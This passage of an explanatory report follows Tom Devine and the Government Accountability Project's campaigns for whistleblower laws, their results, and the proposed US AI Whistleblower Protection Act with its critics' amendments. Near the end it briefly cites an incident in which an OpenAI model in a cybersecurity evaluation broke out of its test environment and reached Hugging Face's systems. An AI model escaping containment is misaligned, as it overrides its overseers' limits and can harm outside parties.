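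An employee first files a complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a branch of the Labor Department. OSHA took on retaliation cases because workplace safety law was among the first to require investigations of retaliation. It investigates the complaint and issues an order. Either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge and appeal the judge's decision to the department's Administrative Review Board. If the department hasn't reached a final decision within 180 days, and the employee didn't cause the delay, the employee can start again before a jury in a federal district court. An employee who wins can get their job back, with lost pay, interest and legal costs.

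Devine told Multinational Monitor in 2002 that GAP had been fighting for such a law since 1985 and that "we've reached the promised land". He saw two serious gaps. The act left out privately held companies, and an employment contract could send disputes to company-sponsored arbitration. But he thought it protected reports of almost any serious misconduct, including reports of contaminated poultry, because shareholders have a right to know anything that could materially affect their investment.

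By 2008 he and Maassarani were telling meat plant workers that they had no right to report contaminated meat. Since 2002 the Labor Department had issued 17 rulings for whistleblowers under the act and 641 against, a success rate of 2.6 percent, and no case had reached a jury trial. The law professor Richard Moberly had studied the first three years and found that most cases before administrative judges failed on procedure or on who and what the act covered. When a judge decided whether there had been retaliation, whistleblowers won 55.6 percent of the time. Those cases were probably stronger than average, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that narrow readings of the act defeated many good claims. Some employees did better by settling, which happened in 11.6 percent of cases at OSHA and 18.3 percent of those before the judges.

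Congress nevertheless kept the idea of a jury trial and improved on it in later laws. The table shows the rules as Devine and Maassarani described them in 2008.

| Law | Who could use it | Time to complain | Access to a jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act, 1970 | Any employee reporting a workplace hazard | 30 days | None |
| Clean Air Act, 1977 | Any employee reporting a violation of the act | 30 days | None |
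| Airline safety law, 2000 | Airline employees and contractors | 90 days | None |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Employees of publicly traded companies | 90 days | After 180 days |
| Nuclear safety law, as amended in 2005 | Nuclear employees and contractors | 180 days | After 365 days |
| Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, 2008 | Makers', distributors' and retailers' employees | 180 days | After 210 days |

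The 2008 law covered about 20 million people and protected those who refused to break product safety rules. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that followed the banking crisis, fixed much of Sarbanes-Oxley. It doubled the deadline for complaints to 180 days, extended coverage to subsidiaries, confirmed the right to a jury trial and stopped companies from enforcing arbitration agreements signed before a dispute arose. That closed one of the two gaps Devine had pointed out in 2002. He also supported a 2007 bill to cover nearly every corporate employee, but it never became law, so employees' rights still depend on their industry and on what they report.

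Devine also wanted whistleblowers to be able to sue over the wrongdoing itself. The False Claims Act lets them sue on the government's behalf when a company defrauds it, and keep 10 to 30 percent of the money recovered. He proposed a "Citizens Enforcement Act" that would extend this to any corporate illegality. Congress hasn't passed such a law, but he told Multinational Monitor that the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body for the Americas, had recommended it to its members in 2000.

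### A model law for the Americas

Under the Inter-American Convention Against Corruption, OAS countries should consider protecting people who report corruption. To help them, the OAS approved a model law that parliaments could copy or adapt. In *International Best Practices for Whistleblower Policies* (2013), Devine and Walden credited GAP with "partnership roles" in drafting the law and getting it approved. Devine, law professor Robert Vaughn and Keith Henderson described the model law in a 2003 article in the George Washington International Law Review. Devine has a stronger claim to authorship here than in his other two main international campaigns, though he shared the work.

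The Organization of American States later produced another model law, the *Model Law to Facilitate and Encourage the Reporting of Acts of Corruption* (2013), which, like any model law, has no force until a country enacts it. It protects officials and others who report corruption "in good faith". Devine opposes that condition because it makes protection depend on the whistleblower's motives, so an employee with a grudge could lose protection even after reporting a real bribe.

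### The World Bank and the United Nations

These organisations are generally immune from lawsuits in national courts, so their own rules matter more to their staff than whistleblower laws do. GAP told the US Senate that it had led successful campaigns for whistleblower policies at the United Nations in 2004 and at the World Bank and the African Development Bank in 2007. The UN issued its policy in December 2005. In *International Best Practices for Whistleblower Policies at Intergovernmental Organizations*, a checklist for judging such policies, Devine (2006) says GAP also helped draft the UN policy. GAP did not mention drafting the two banks' policies in its Senate testimony.

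The UN policy was a gain for staff because it let them go public in some circumstances, but they have found it hard to enforce. In 2016, posts on *Tom Devine's Page*, a site run by his publisher, Berrett-Koehler, reported that the UN Appeals Tribunal had ruled that it had no jurisdiction over a complaint by two whistleblowers. According to one headline, UN whistleblowers "Cannot be Protected". One ruling is limited evidence for such a broad claim, and GAP isn't neutral, because it represents UN whistleblowers. But staff who can't take a retaliation claim to a tribunal depend on the goodwill of the managers they may have accused.

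### The European directive

The European Union's directive of October 2019 has had much wider effects, because every member state had to write it into national law. The European Commission drafted the directive, and the European Parliament and the member governments amended and adopted it. Devine pressed for it as an outside advocate, as did campaigners across Europe, so his share of the credit is hard to measure, though Sunshine Week calls him a "driving force" behind EU policy.

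The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers, and most public bodies, to set up channels for reporting wrongdoing. It protects people who use them or go to the authorities, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove it had another reason. The directive protects people who go public only in certain situations, such as when the authorities didn't act in time or the danger is imminent. Its full title, given in the Vance Center's *Review of International Standards for Whistleblower Protection* (2024), refers to people who report "breaches of Union law", so people who report other wrongdoing are protected only where a country chooses to include them. The directive largely excludes national security.

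In *Lessons Learned*, which he based on talks in Prague and Bratislava in late 2023, Devine called the required channels a possible breakthrough but also a possible trap. A dishonest employer could use its channel to find out who is about to cause trouble and get rid of them first. He wants the people who run these channels to be independent, report directly to the head of the organisation and be protected from retaliation themselves.

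Devine has travelled to 36 countries as an advocate, according to Sunshine Week, and has gone on speaking tours for the US State Department, where he is known informally as the "Ambassador of Whistleblowing". He helped found and sits on the board of the Whistleblowing International Network, which links groups like GAP around the world. He has trained judges and police in Serbia, where the law requires judges who hear whistleblower cases to have special training, a rare requirement.

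### Do these laws work?

In *Are whistleblowing laws working?*, Feinstein, Devine and colleagues (2021) compared 37 countries that had passed national whistleblower laws before 2018. GAP carried out the study with the International Bar Association, a worldwide lawyers' organisation. The authors scored each law against 20 criteria, such as whether it protects relatives and people who refuse to break the law, and then looked for published decisions in retaliation cases.

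In 22 of the 37 countries they found none. In the other 15, whistleblowers won 80 of 379 decisions on the merits, or 21 percent. Whistleblowers did worse in countries with many cases. In one year they won 31 of 224 cases in England, Scotland and Wales, and US federal employees won 7 of 65 decisions on the merits under the Whistleblower Protection Act.

These figures leave out settlements, which may be where the laws help most. In 2018, OSHA found illegal retaliation in less than 3 percent of its formal decisions, but counting settlements, 19.6 percent of complainants got some relief. If employers tend to settle the cases they expect to lose, the published decisions will make the laws look weaker than they are.

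A high score didn't guarantee that whistleblowers would win. The United States, Australia and the EU directive scored highest, with 16 points out of 20, yet American whistleblowers usually lost. Norway scored 1, and the only whistleblower in its published decisions won. The authors acknowledge that Norwegian labour law already protects employees well, which may be part of the reason, but a single case proves very little. Serbia scored 15, and whistleblowers there won 80 percent of 15 final decisions. Training may have helped, but 15 decisions is also a small sample. Another weakness of the scoring is that the checklist grew out of GAP's own experience, and Devine had campaigned for some of the laws he was grading.

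Canada's federal law also scored 1, and it had worked poorly in practice. A whistleblower needs a government commissioner's permission to take a retaliation claim to the special tribunal. Since Canada passed the law in 2005, the tribunal had decided only two cases, and the whistleblowers lost both. Devine often compares weak laws to cardboard shields, which look like protection until someone relies on them. In 2022 he told the Canadian broadcaster CTV that Canada's was "more like a tissue paper shield". GAP also assessed the law of the province of Prince Edward Island, found that it only partly met 3 of the 20 criteria, and said GAP would have to warn whistleblowers against using it.

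In *Protecting whistle-blowers in the public service*, a survey for the International Labour Organization, Roche (2025) found that international bodies give fairly consistent advice but national laws still differ widely. In response to the low success rate, Devine advises whistleblowers to plan a fresh start before they expose themselves, because even those who win can seldom go back to work for an employer they have beaten in court. One option he suggests is to find a new job, resign from the old one, and get the new employer's consent before revealing anything.

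## How did he come to the question of AI company employees?

Devine doesn't appear to have spoken publicly about AI companies or their employees. *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* (Bloomberg Tax, 2024), which Bloomberg Law also published, on 4 November 2024, covers AI workers' demands for legal protection. It quotes Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had represented OpenAI employees, and Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, but not Devine. The closest Devine seems to have come is his advice to technology workers in The Tech Worker Handbook.

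His known connection with the subject is through GAP, and AI is a small part of its work. The nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative's directory entry, *Government Accountability Project*, names Devine as legal director but describes GAP as "not specifically focused on tech or AI". According to the entry, GAP has looked into the legal protections for people at the leading AI companies and wants stronger protections for technology workers generally.

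The GAP lawyer who has spoken about AI is Dana Gold, its senior counsel and director of advocacy and strategy. In June 2024 she told TechTarget, for its article *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, that employees of private companies like OpenAI were "very vulnerable legally". She feared it would take a catastrophe to bring stronger protection. She pointed out that even a 2022 law requiring companies to report certain cyber incidents has no section protecting employees who help enforce it.

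Gold thought Congress was unlikely to act. She suggested that the industry adopt professional standards like those of doctors and engineers, and that employers promise in their contracts not to retaliate. Such a promise could give an employee grounds to sue, but only at companies willing to make it. Nothing on record shows whether Devine agrees with her.

### What brought whistleblower lawyers to AI

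In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements or lose their vested equity, the company stake they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explained that the terms would have stopped former employees from criticising OpenAI indefinitely, even using public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to AIWI. OpenAI apologised and released current and former employees from the ban on criticism.

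A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated (Whistleblower Network News, *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*).

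They were largely right about federal law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may cover some AI employees, but only for reports of financial wrongdoing. The law professor Geoffrey Rapp told TechTarget that someone might have some protection for saying a company had lied to investors about AI risks, but might have none for warning about the risks themselves. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that an employee would have to guess whether a concern was "enough of a financial issue" for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

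State law is more disputed. Kohn told TechTarget that about 45 states, including California, protect employees under a general public policy rule, and that a valid concern about a catastrophe should be enough to qualify. But *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that most states protect only reports of legal violations. Either way, an employee who spoke out would depend on how a court interpreted a rule that wasn't written with AI in mind.

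In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley's office received a copy of their letter, according to ABC News (*OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). In August, Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the agreements.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

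Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the House version. On 2 June the Office of Senator Coons (2025), the bill's leading Democratic cosponsor, listed GAP among six organisations that endorsed it.

GAP was also one of 22 groups that signed a letter to the chairman of the Senate committee handling the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* dates the letter to 10 June 2025. The groups argued that technology employees had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", and that the public and policymakers had needed their evidence.

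The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire technology at or beyond the state of the art. A violation is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately when AI poses a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to people's health or safety. Whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief that they are reporting one of these.

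The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors at both private and publicly traded companies. They can report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or Congress. Inside the company, they can go to a supervisor or to anyone they reasonably believe has the authority to deal with the problem.

Sayidali and colleagues applied the bill to a real incident, in which an OpenAI model in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any current law would protect an engineer who saw this coming, told her manager, got no answer and wrote to a senator. Under the bill, if OpenAI fired her a month later, the timing would help her show that the letter contributed to her firing. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would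 have fired her anyway.

She would first complain to the Labor Department. If it took more than 180 days to reach a final decision, and she hadn't caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with her old seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

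Much of this comes from laws that Devine or GAP campaigned for, or fixes a gap that Devine had complained about.

| Part of the bill | Earlier law | Devine's connection |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantial and specific danger" | Civil Service Reform Act, 1978, and the WPA | Campaigned for the WPA, but the phrase is older |
| Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence | WPA, 1989 | Says he worked on it for four years |
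| Court after 180 days at the Labor Department | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | GAP had sought such a law since 1985 |
| No forced arbitration | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Had criticised the gap in 2002 |
| Double back pay | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | No documented role |

No published account seems to credit Devine with drafting the bill. Grassley, who had helped write the Sarbanes-Oxley protections, already knew these provisions well. The bill also continues Congress's habit of protecting different groups of employees through separate laws, which Devine has long criticised. National Law Review cites the laws for nuclear, airline and federal employees as precedents for an AI law, but in 2007 Devine supported a single law for nearly all corporate employees.

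The bill may also repeat an old problem with deadlines. It gives whistleblowers up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after they learn the relevant facts, to go to court, with a limit of ten years. But they must first complain to the Labor Department under the procedure of the 2000 airline safety law, which has a 90-day deadline. Unless Congress clarifies this, someone who waits four months could lose the right to a jury trial, even though the bill seems to allow years to seek one.

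### What the critics want changed

The most detailed criticism comes from people who want the bill to pass. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, proposed amendments on behalf of the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. They object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which the WPA doesn't contain. A company could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had nothing to report.

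Gitau and colleagues go a little too far in saying that whistleblowers would have to prove the response inadequate, because the bill protects a reasonable belief. But an engineer who is the first to notice a danger can't yet say that the company has failed to respond to it, so the bill might not protect her first warning to her manager. Devine's handbook generally recommends taking that step first. Removing the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues suggest, would solve both problems.

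Another criticism is that the bill does too little about agreements that keep people silent. It stops a company from using a nondisclosure agreement against someone who has made a protected report, but an employee who doesn't know this may never report anything. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable.

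An SEC rule already prohibits companies from imposing agreements that impede reports to the agency, even if the agreements silence no one. One case brought under the rule ended in an $18 million penalty. Gitau and colleagues want a similar ban in the AI bill. The SEC can bring cases itself, but the AI bill relies on individual whistleblowers to complain, so the ban would need an enforcer. A simpler partial remedy would be to make AI companies include in their agreements the notice of whistleblower rights that the 2012 law requires in federal agencies' agreements.

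The bill also leaves out many outside testers of AI systems, because it covers only people the employer pays. If an independent evaluation organisation works with an AI company under an unpaid partnership, the company isn't the researchers' employer. It could legally cut off their access if they found that it had misreported their results. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. That would help invited testers, but probably not independent researchers who find a danger in a product already on sale.

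The unresolved question with the most money at stake is whether back pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing that the median Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Suppose such an engineer receives half her pay in equity and is out of work for a year after being fired. If a court counts only her salary as back pay, doubling it gives her about $557,000, which is no more than she would have earned in that year. If equity counts too, she gets about $1.1 million.

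Courts have disagreed about whether unvested equity, which an employee hasn't yet fully earned, counts as pay. Vested equity may be safer. Gitau and colleagues think the bill would probably let an employee recover it, but Sayidali and colleagues are less sure and want the bill to say that taking it back is retaliation. Kokotajlo's experience is a good reason to settle this in the bill and not leave it to the courts.

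The bill doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press or the public, although the 2024 open letter asked for a right to warn. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosures if other channels had failed or were futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. Federal employees already have a direct right to go public with most unclassified information, and the air marshal Robert MacLean relied on it in his case. Gitau and colleagues nevertheless call such a right unprecedented in the United States.

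They also want protection for people who report violations of state AI laws, and for foreign employees whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer. The bill's sponsors don't seem to have replied publicly to these proposals.

### Where the bill stands

Neither chamber has passed the bill as a standalone measure. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center, described both versions as still pending in 2026. In June, Grassley and Coons proposed adding nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version. It is unclear whether either version included the AI amendment.

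The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from the Office of Representative Obernolte dated 2 June, also includes a section against retaliation. A House subcommittee has proposed a system for reporting AI incidents at the Pentagon, with some provision for protected disclosures, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026).

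A California law, SB 53, already protects some AI employees. Sayidali and colleagues write that it covers safety warnings only about catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Someone who warned that a model might cause ten deaths could therefore qualify for protection under the federal bill but not under California's law.

If Congress doesn't pass the AI protections before its current term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.
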